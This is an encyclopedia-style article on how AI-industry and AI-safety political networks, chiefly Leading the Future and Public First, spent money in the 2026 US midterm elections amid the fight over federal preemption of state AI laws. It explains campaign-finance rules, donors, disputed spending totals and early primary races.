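# AI regulation and campaign money in the November 2026 US midterm elections

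## How AI rules and outside money came together in the 2026 elections

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation drew heavy campaign spending in the 2026 United States congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees aligned with the AI industry, backed candidates who want light regulation and a single national set of rules. Public First, a rival network partly funded by the AI company Anthropic, backed candidates who want stronger safeguards. These two networks and some smaller groups spent more than $110 million, and several candidates who favored stricter rules won. The contest grew out of a dispute over whether the federal government should override state AI laws. The groups largely used methods that the cryptocurrency industry had used successfully in 2024.

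### Elections and outside money

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters choose all 435 members of the House of Representatives, who serve two years, and about a third of the 100 senators, who serve six. The 2026 ballot included 35 Senate seats, two of them in special elections to fill vacancies. Midterms decide who controls Congress and its power to pass or block laws, investigate the administration and, in the Senate, confirm or reject the president's nominees.

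Parties pick their candidates in primary elections, which in 2026 ran from March 3 to September 15. In most states each party holds its own primary. A few states, including California and Alaska, put every candidate on a single ballot and send the top two or top four on to November. Where one party almost always wins, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, and far fewer people vote in it than in the general election. An outside group that wants to change who holds such a seat therefore has the most to gain by spending before the primary.

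Federal law treats the vehicles for political money quite differently.

| | What one donor may give | Dealings with candidates | Disclosure of donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's own campaign | $3,500 per person per election in 2025–26; nothing from companies | The candidate controls it | Names donors of more than $200 |
| Super PAC | Any sum, from people or companies | May not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them | Names donors of more than $200 |
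| Nonprofit advocacy group, or 501(c)(4) | Any sum, from people or companies | May not give to federal candidates or coordinate its spending with them | Generally names no one |

An independent expenditure is money spent to openly support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Super PACs and nonprofit advocacy groups both make such expenditures and must report them to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), within a day or two when the sums are large. The public can therefore see fairly quickly how much a group has spent for or against a candidate, but finding out whose money it was can be harder. A nonprofit advocacy group can buy advertisements without naming its donors, as long as politics is not its main purpose. Journalists call this dark money. The nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, whose reports then list the nonprofit but not its donors. Advertisements that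 praise or attack a politician's record without urging a vote may not appear in the independent expenditure reports at all, so totals built from those reports are best read as minimums.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, personally gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with President Donald Trump, according to a Reuters report cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). That was about seven thousand times the limit on what he could have given a single candidate for one election.

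Outside groups can easily outspend the candidates. In Alaska's 2026 Senate race, the Democrat, Mary Peltola, had raised $36.9 million by mid-October, and the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, had raised $11.5 million. Hanson (2026) reported in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* that independent spending on the race passed $100 million. Roughly $83 million of that went to attacking one candidate or the other.

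### State laws and the case for overriding them

By the middle of 2025, the states had made most of the country's AI law. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more had been proposed, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. They covered subjects such as discrimination by automated systems, deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio) and transparency, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Later that year, the legislatures of California and New York passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and legislators behind both laws later ran for Congress.

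Congress passed no general AI law. As of mid-2025, it had not taken up a comprehensive bill and had gone no further than regulating sexually explicit deepfakes, according to *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The industry sought preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The fullest official case for it is the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order that Trump signed that December. The order says state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The reasoning is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a company of ten people must read and follow the same statutes as a company of ten thousand. The order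 adds that some states regulate conduct beyond their own borders, and that some push ideological bias into AI models. As an example of the latter, it suggests that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may force models to give false results. The overarching argument is international competition. The order describes a race with "adversaries", and supporters of preemption in Congress named China, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

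A developer that sells one model in every state has a real problem if two states impose incompatible requirements on it. But having many state laws doesn't necessarily create many conflicts, since a developer can comply with both a statute on deepfakes and one on self-driving cars. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that preemption was the top priority of large companies including Microsoft and Meta, so it was not mainly a start-up cause.

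Opponents mostly disagreed with supporters about how strict national rules should be and whether they should come before state laws were cancelled, rather than about whether to have them. If Congress cancels state laws before writing its own, there are no rules at all, and the companies have little reason to help pass any. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, cited children's safety and online privacy, saying in a statement that until Congress passes its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also wanted a federal framework, but one that kept consumer protections.

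### The moratorium of 2025 and the executive order

In May 2025, in the first serious attempt at preemption, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium offered no federal standard to replace state rules. Republicans were moving the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. The Byrd Rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if they are mainly about something other than the budget.

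Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban on enforcing state AI laws as a condition on federal money. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional funds from a federal broadband program, according to *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The Senate parliamentarian accepted the condition. Reason magazine reported that it applied to $500 million of new money, while Senator Maria Cantwell argued that it endangered the program's entire $42 billion.

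Opponents of the pause included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Blackburn and Cruz then agreed on a compromise that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted certain state laws, but it collapsed during an all-night voting session. Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no.

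Congress was not nearly unanimous against preemption, although people have since cited the 99–1 vote as proof that it was. The House had already passed the ban, and by the time of the Senate vote Cruz, its chief advocate, was urging colleagues to remove it, as Hendrix noted. The episode showed that enough Republicans disliked the moratorium to endanger the bill, which passed the Senate without it by 51 votes to 50. Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn but gave up on that plan in early December.

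Trump acted alone on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law; for that the government needs an act of Congress, or a rule that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it. The order set several agencies to work on the states by other means:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
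- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on it would lose access to some remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state rules that alter a model's truthful outputs.
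- Two White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

That draft bill was to leave in place state laws on child safety, most data center matters and the states' own use of AI. The order lists no such exceptions for the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order "neutered" the states and favored industry lobbyists against the wishes of voters. The first claim goes too far, because state laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress removed them. Still, a legislature that expects a federal lawsuit and a smaller broadband grant may well hesitate to regulate AI. For the industry, the order was a poor substitute for a statute because the next president could revoke it. A statute needed votes in Congress, and the elections were eleven months away.

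### The cryptocurrency precedent

The AI industry had a recent model for winning such votes. Fairshake, a super PAC network funded mostly by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, entered the 2024 elections with more money than almost any other outside group. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that Fairshake helped elect more than 50 candidates and that AI companies copied its strategy.

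Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties, so that the industry would have allies whichever side won, and attacked a few opponents as a warning to others. In early 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic representative and critic of the industry who was running in California's Senate primary. The advertisements attacked Porter's character and hardly mentioned cryptocurrency, which few voters cared about. Porter came third. That autumn Fairshake spent far more against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who also lost but won a Senate seat again in 2026.

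It is unclear how many of these results Fairshake caused, since many of the winners it backed had easy races and Porter was already behind in the polls. But the strategy could work without proof that the money had decided those races. A member of Congress undecided on a cryptocurrency bill could see that a vote against the industry might bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising, and that a vote for it carried little risk at home. In July 2025 Congress passed the industry's first major bill, on tokens tied to the dollar, with votes from both parties.

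Leading the Future set out to repeat this and had raised $125 million, GZERO Media reported early in 2026. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI bill. There was reason to doubt that the method would work for AI. Voters had no settled opinion of cryptocurrency, but only 26% viewed AI positively in a poll cited by GZERO Media, and Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about it. In a May 2025 survey cited by Sanders and Schneier, more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. An attack financed by an unpopular industry also gives its target something to campaign on. An analyst told GZERO Media that Bores could pose as the victim of "a small group of AI oligarchs."

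### The result in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, by more than the first counts indicated. The next morning, Franzen reported that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands. On November 17, the Associated Press called Alaska for Peltola, which gave Democrats 56 Senate seats, up from 47 before the election. The 56 include two independents who sit with the Democrats. Republicans hold the other 44.

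Democrats have 260 House seats and Republicans have 173, with two Louisiana districts going to runoffs on December 12. The Associated Press called the last other race on December 3, after a recount in southern Minnesota, and described the Democratic majority as the party's largest since 1992 (ABC News, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount*, 2026). Johnson, a high school math teacher, won by 317 votes in a district that the Republican incumbent had carried by nearly 17 percentage points two years earlier. Nationally, Democrats led the House vote by about 14 points. A swing that large helped Democrats regardless of their views on AI, which makes it harder to claim that a particular candidate won because of the issue or in spite of the money.

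The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Trump remains president for two more years, and as Franzen pointed out, the election does not by itself reverse any executive policy, including the order on state AI laws.

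## The two funding networks and how much they spent

Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, supplied most of the AI money in the 2026 elections. They disagree about regulation but have nearly the same structure: a super PAC for Democratic candidates, another for Republican candidates, and a nonprofit advocacy group that does not have to disclose its donors. Separate committees let a network praise a Democrat for resisting Trump in one state and a Republican for supporting him in another. Voters who check who paid for an advertisement see a group that seems to support only their own party.

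### Leading the Future

Leading the Future formed on August 15, 2025, according to Wikiwand's *Leading the Future*, about six weeks after the Senate deleted the moratorium on state AI laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found it. Zac Moffatt runs it with Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to Fairshake. The network has close ties to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that worked on the cryptocurrency campaign, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

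Its stated mission, as quoted by KERA News (2026), is to fight policies that would hold back innovation, let China take the lead in AI or slow the spread of the technology's benefits, and to fight the people who support those policies. In practice, its main demand is a single federal framework that overrides stricter state rules. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto denied opposing state laws as such and pointed out that the group supports New York's law on frontier AI. It did so only after the governor had obtained weaker reporting rules and smaller penalties. The group says it gives to both parties because an AI bill will need 60 votes in the Senate.

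The lead committee mostly passes money to Think Big, which spends it on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends it on Republicans. A third super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads for supporters of data centers in mid-October 2026. The nonprofit arm, Build American AI, promotes the industry's legislative program instead of candidates, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported before the nonprofit's first campaign.

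Four people gave nearly all the money that the network's super PACs disclosed. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna Brockman, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $80.8 million in receipts, of which these four gave $75 million. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity also contributed.

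Greg Brockman and his wife jointly gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and he gave a separate $25 million to the pro-Trump MAGA Inc. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman withdrew a planned second $25 million for Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI employees objected.

Leading the Future announced much more money than it disclosed. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) put its claim at more than $140 million by April. But the lead committee reported receiving $50.1 million in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. Those amounts make up its entire recorded total of $75.1 million, so it took in almost nothing after March. The larger claims probably included promised donations, such as Brockman's second gift, and money for the nonprofit. Some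 later coverage wrongly treated the $125 million as an FEC figure.

By October the network's fundraising had stalled. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), its lead committee reported no new donations for the third quarter, and Conway's spokesman said that Conway regretted giving. The network still had more than $20 million, though, and had spent less than half of what it had received.

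### Public First

Former House members Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. The Public First super PAC registered on December 12, 2025, according to Citation Needed. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. A nonprofit, Public First Action, heads the network and finances the super PACs.

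Public First Action campaigns for safety rules, transparency and stronger oversight of AI companies. It has fought attempts to preempt state laws, although its position is less absolute than its opponents suggest. Carson told CNBC that if Congress produced a comprehensive federal approach, "then preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order." Both networks accept some regulation and want protections for children online. They differ mainly over how much regulation Congress must enact before it overrides state laws.

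The best-known donor is Anthropic, which gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026). It doubled the total to $40 million in July (Hindustan Times, *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*, 2026). Under Anthropic's terms, the nonprofit may use the money to educate the public about AI policy but not to influence federal elections.

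Individual employees gave directly to the super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million in May. Four of the company's technical staff gave in June: Peter Lofgren $999,900, Shauna Kravec $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000 and Nicholas Joseph $250,000. Citation Needed's *Public First* groups such gifts by employer, so the roughly $3.15 million it lists under Anthropic is personal money, not the company's. A University of California employee gave $500,000, and Google DeepMind staff gave $250,000.

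These named gifts paid for only a small part of the campaign. By the eve of the election, Public First Action had put $24.3 million into the three super PACs: $15.4 million into Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million into Defending Our Values and $1 million into Public First PAC. These figures come from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, the money came from other donors, and the public does not know who most of them are.

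Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from others. Carson said those donors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X. Calling Public First's election campaign "Anthropic-funded" is therefore only loosely correct. Anthropic's grant did help the campaign indirectly, because a nonprofit with $40 million for public education can put more of its other donations into elections.

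Public First's money reaches its super PACs largely through a nonprofit, so Leading the Future is more open about who paid for its election spending, even though it wants lighter rules for its donors' companies. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* acknowledged that Leading the Future's Build American AI almost certainly has hidden donors too, but noted that it is not that network's main way of influencing elections. Some critics also argue that Anthropic supports rules that would benefit its own business.

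### Smaller groups and Meta's state committees

Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance with support from technology workers. Its super PAC and nonprofit had together raised $11.7 million by mid-October. The group campaigned for AI safety rules and workers' rights, and it spent $1.2 million opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Some of those candidates were Democrats, and others in the party complained that opposing them could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI, Curi reported.

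Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, entered late and announced $4 million of spending in October. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the group backed candidates who favored regulating AI and data centers, and that its candidates won all six races in which it spent money. On the other side, Innovation Council Action, led by longtime Trump adviser Taylor Budowich, shares the industry's aim of a single national framework, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

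Leading the Future had to advertise its wealth to deter legislators, but the publicity also helped its opponents raise money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising was a reason to start giving to candidates of both parties who took AI risks seriously. Eliosoff thought that in 2024 cryptocurrency money had too much influence on most candidates' positions on regulation, and did not want that to happen again.

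Meta, the owner of Facebook, put its money mainly into state politics. It funded super PACs that tried to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another super PAC, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Particle News, an automated news digest, listed $45 million for Meta's American Technology Excellence Project and $65 million for new committees that each support one party. The $45 million is probably part of the $65 million, so adding them would overstate what Meta gave.

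Leading the Future also funded a committee that supported Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Federal reports of independent expenditures cover only candidates for Congress and the presidency, so they leave out spending on state races like this one.

### Why the published totals differ

Journalists and campaigners published totals for AI money that ranged from $29 million to $250 million. Most of the differences come from which groups and kinds of spending they counted.

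*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (Bloomberg, November 7, 2026, carried by NDTV Profit) put the two sides' combined spending at more than $110 million. Public First put its own spending at more than $63 million. Technology writer Molly White runs Tech Influence Watch, which totals the independent expenditures in FEC filings. Her election-day article, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), gave $79 million for AI super PACs and $250 million for AI and cryptocurrency combined. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), published in Newsweek, gave $29 million for the pro-AI side alone.

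| Published total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $110 million | Bloomberg, November 7 | Spending by both sides of the AI dispute; probably includes items outside federal filings |
| Over $63 million | Public First | The network's own count; much higher than its federal independent expenditures |
| $79 million | White, November 3 | Independent expenditures by all AI super PACs, on both sides, for 68 House and Senate seats |
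| $29 million | Rouhandeh, October 30 | Direct spending by pro-AI groups; apparently only spending in support of candidates |
| $250 million | White, November 3 | The $79 million above plus $170.5 million from cryptocurrency super PACs |

The $79 million is the best basis for comparing candidates and races, since anyone can check it against individual filings. Leading the Future accounts for $37.6 million of it, and Public First had reported $23.3 million by October 22. The remaining $18 million or so came from smaller groups and from Public First's spending after that date.

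Public First's own count is about $40 million higher than its reported independent expenditures. Part of the gap may be gifts to other committees, such as the $3 million it gave in October to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress. Issue advertising and state races could account for more of it. In July, the nonprofit also announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Bloomberg's total is a little over $30 million higher than White's, so such spending by Public First would be enough to explain the difference.

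Newsweek's $29 million figure seems to leave out money spent opposing candidates. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, a total of $29.4 million. It spent another $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who was its first target. Newsweek also reported $21 million from groups skeptical of AI, including $11 million supporting candidates. The $11 million can't include all of Public First's spending in support of candidates, because Public First spent $13.2 million supporting Bores alone.

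White divides the $79 million by party into $50.2 million that benefited Democrats and $28.8 million that benefited Republicans. These totals overstate the networks' preference for Democrats. Almost all of the difference comes from one Democratic primary, in which the two networks spent about $21 million for and against Bores. All of that money is counted as benefiting Democrats, because an attack on one Democrat in a primary is treated as help for the others.

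#### Money raised, transferred and spent

Adding figures from different stages counts the same dollars repeatedly. For example, a dollar that Andreessen gives to Leading the Future can be reported five times. Leading the Future reports receiving it and then transferring it to Think Big. Think Big reports receiving it, reports spending it on an advertisement, and includes it again in an independent expenditure report that names the candidate.

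Leading the Future's super PACs took in $80.8 million from outside the network. The lead committee passed $40 million to Think Big and American Mission, and the network made $37.6 million of independent expenditures. Adding the three figures counts the same money more than once and gives $158.4 million, almost twice what the network took in. Public First's total would also be inflated by counting the $4 million that the employees' super PAC passed to Jobs and Democracy, because that money had already been counted as a donation.

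Totals for money raised also vary with the method of counting:

- At the end of June, CNBC put the two networks together at more than $200 million raised and at least $44 million spent. The first figure relied on the groups' own announcements, and the second on FEC data.
- In mid-August, Tech Influence Watch had found $107 million raised and $55.5 million spent in federal races, as Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported.
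- Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) had reached more than $237 million raised and $54 million spent by June 12. That advocacy group covered 17 committees and used tax and other public records as well as FEC filings.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits. This includes gifts from donors connected to OpenAI and donors connected to Anthropic, so it is not a total for opponents of regulation. The $48 million that Curi reported for AI safety advocates covers individual donors as well as groups.

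#### Where and when the networks spent

The networks spent most of their money before the end of summer. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), reports that they put $50.7 million into primaries, of which about $21 million concerned Bores. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Just 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races.

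White found that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive contests. This is compatible with Sledge's 5 percent because White includes close primaries and the cryptocurrency industry's much larger spending, while Sledge counts only AI money in contested general elections.

Sledge's sources thought the groups had retreated because the public disliked AI and data centers. That may be right, although outside money also has more effect in a primary. Leading the Future then spent more in the last days, mainly on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. It spent a total of $5.2 million supporting Graham, who lost.

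Leading the Future reported spending on 50 races and Public First on 14. Public First spent more per race, mostly because 56 percent of its money went to the Bores race. In their other races, Leading the Future averaged about $600,000 per race and Public First nearly $800,000. Leading the Future spent nothing against Republicans, and Public First spent nothing against Democrats in the filings up to October 22.

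### The Delaware companies

Super PACs must report their spending as well as their donors. American Mission and Think Big reported paying almost all the money they spent to two new Delaware companies. By late October, American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarized these findings from The Intercept. The payments covered services including consulting, ad production and buying airtime. They account for the more than $30 million of Leading the Future's spending that The Intercept traced to Delaware companies.

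Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group that favors stricter limits on political money, complained to the FEC on May 5. By then, Think Big had paid Lantern over $6.4 million, or 96.8 percent of its spending, and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge over $4.1 million, or 94.4 percent. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that such new and unknown firms could not have supplied so many services themselves and must have passed the work to established companies, whose names the public should know. Lantern and Summit Ridge registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

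A super PAC can legally hire a consulting firm that then hires others. The dispute is whether Lantern and Summit Ridge were real, independent firms or existed only to keep other names out of the reports, as Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) claims. The registration dates and addresses make that claim plausible but don't prove it, since consultants might also set up a company for one large client.

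The super PACs denied wrongdoing and said they had complied with campaign finance law (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). Leading the Future also told Wired that its methods were legal, but did not answer The Intercept's questions. The FEC could not settle the matter before the election because it had too few commissioners to act on complaints.

The arrangement hid the people who made and placed the advertisements, but not the donors, whom the super PACs had already named. Campaign Legal Center suggests that these contractors may have wanted to avoid publicity over working against AI regulation. Political consultants also tend to work for one party, and a Democratic firm might lose clients if they learned that the group paying it was also helping Republicans.

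### What the advertisements were about

The advertisements often did not mention AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns from the two networks' super PACs. Leading the Future financed both Think Big, which praised the Democrat Ben McAdams in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, which called the Republican Chris Gober in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

Public First's committees did much the same in Texas, where they supported Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and Colin Allred, a Democrat, with advertisements that took opposite positions on Trump. None of these four examples mentioned AI. Particle News reported that the groups' advertisements in the spring primaries had focused on immigration, health care and Trump. Koltai's sample came from online video, so it does not measure how often television advertisements or mailings mentioned AI.

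Leading the Future had an obvious reason to keep AI out of its advertisements. In a Data for Progress poll of over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew that an AI super PAC had backed that person. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future, paid for the poll, and people's answers to such a question may not predict their votes. Even so, a strategist who saw that result would probably not mention AI in an advertisement.

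Public First's silence on AI in its advertisements is harder to explain, because most voters agree with its position. Its strategists may have judged that voters cared more about other subjects, or that talking about a candidate's attitude to Trump was the quickest way to win a primary. Either way, a victory after such advertisements is weak evidence that voters chose the candidate for a position on AI.

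The networks discussed AI more openly when they weren't supporting a particular candidate. Build American AI ran campaigns about the industry's legislative program. Its contractors also approached left-leaning influencers on TikTok and Instagram about promoting the industry's arguments, without telling audiences who was paying. Wired reported the outreach in the spring, and Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) condemned it as deceptive.

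#### Advertisements made with AI

These totals measure the networks' spending, not what campaigns spent on advertisements made with AI tools. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) also distinguishes AI's role in the election from its role as a political issue. The $79 million would include the full cost of an advertisement about immigration that Think Big paid a film crew to make, but not the cost of a candidate's advertisement about grocery prices made with a video generator.

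FEC reports list the recipient, amount and purpose of each payment, but not the software the recipient used, so they don't show how much was spent on AI-made advertisements. Any campaign or group could run such advertisements. Spending on political advertising of all kinds passed $11 billion in the election, and the AI super PACs' $79 million was less than 1 percent of that.

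## The spring primaries in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

The first congressional primaries to involve AI money were held in March 2026, in Texas and North Carolina on March 3 and in Illinois on March 17. Leading the Future's three best-funded candidates all won on March 3, and it later won one of its two Illinois races. Public First's candidate in North Carolina won by 1,171 votes, while its three Texas candidates went to runoffs in May. Each network chose which races to enter, so its record depends partly on how strong its candidates already were.

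### Why the networks began with these seats

Most of these primaries were in safe seats. Bloomberg Government's *Super PACs Swarm Illinois Democratic Primary* (2026) described the Democratic winners in the Chicago area as "shoo-ins in November", so outside groups had to spend by March to influence who won those seats. Many of the seats were also open, with no incumbent running. In Texas, retirements and a new congressional map had created an unusual number of open seats. An open seat is easier to win than one held by an incumbent, and a newcomer who wins a safe one may keep it for decades.

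Low turnout also makes primaries cheaper to influence. In North Carolina's 1st District, 26,624 votes won the Republican nomination, while about 314,000 people voted there in November. Primary voters can't use party labels to tell the candidates apart, and many know little about any of them, so a simple biographical advertisement can have more effect than it would in the autumn.

House candidates often have little money for their own advertising. By mid-May, outside groups had paid for 89 percent of the nearly $4.6 million spent on television, radio and digital advertising in the Texas runoffs, up from 29 percent in 2020, according to AdImpact figures in The Texas Tribune (2026).

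The networks mostly looked for candidates who already agreed with them. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the strategy was "to elect kindred spirits", but cautioned that new members might have little influence on policy. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, saw the spending as partly a signal to other politicians, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). A network that wants politicians to fear it can build a winning record cheaply by backing candidates who are already favored to win.

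Among the main recipients of AI money in the March primaries, only Valerie Foushee of North Carolina was a sitting member of Congress. Those races do not fit well with Kovacevich's other claim, that AI groups usually support incumbents, who tend to win anyway.

### Leading the Future's Republicans

American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC, spent $747,550 on Chris Gober in Texas's 10th District and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann in the 8th, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. Gober had been the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, and Steinmann was a former Justice Department official. Trump had endorsed both. Each won more than half the vote, enough to avoid a runoff in Texas. Steinmann took 68 percent, according to the construction trade association AGC (2026), in a district Trump had carried 63 percent to 36.

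The group spent less, almost $130,000, on Jace Yarbrough, who became the nominee in the 32nd District when the second-place candidate withdrew from the runoff. In the 19th District, it stayed out of the first round, in which the businessman Tom Sell won 40 percent of the vote, more than twice any rival's share. It then spent about $579,000 on Sell in the first weeks of the runoff campaign. Sell's own campaign had spent less than $200,000 on advertising by mid-May.

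In North Carolina's 1st District, American Mission spent $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout, who won the Republican primary with 39.5 percent of the vote. The runner-up, a county sheriff, received 34.5 percent. Buckhout had been the party's nominee in 2024, and by the end of March her campaign had raised $2.7 million, about eight times as much as the sheriff's.

### Public First's candidates in Texas

Defending Our Values PAC, Public First's Republican arm, spent more on Carlos De La Cruz than on any other Texas candidate. De La Cruz, an Air Force veteran, was running in the 35th District, around San Antonio. On his website, he supported AI development along with tighter export controls on computer chips and better security at AI labs, two policies that many safety advocates also want.

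The PAC spent almost $480,000 before the March vote. Trump had endorsed De La Cruz by then, but De La Cruz finished behind John Lujan, a state representative, in a field of 11. The PAC then spent about $1 million more on the runoff, for a total of $1.49 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. De La Cruz had raised $513,000, according to a May voter guide from KSAT (2026), a San Antonio television station. Cryptocurrency groups also supported him.

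De La Cruz won the runoff on May 26 and thanked Trump for the endorsement. Texas Public Radio's *Trump-backed Carlos De La Cruz wins GOP runoff* (2026) also counted the result among a series of wins for Trump's candidates. But the endorsement alone had not put De La Cruz first in March. The PAC's advertisements may well have helped by telling more voters about it. Supporters of the nine other candidates who had dropped out since the first round could also have made the difference.

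Public First had helped De La Cruz win the nomination. In November, De La Cruz lost to the Democrat Johnny Garcia, a sheriff's deputy, even though Republicans had redrawn the district in their favor, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Johnny Garcia wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Three forecasters had rated the seat "Likely Republican" in March, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas' 35th Congressional District election, 2026 (May 26 Republican primary runoff)*.

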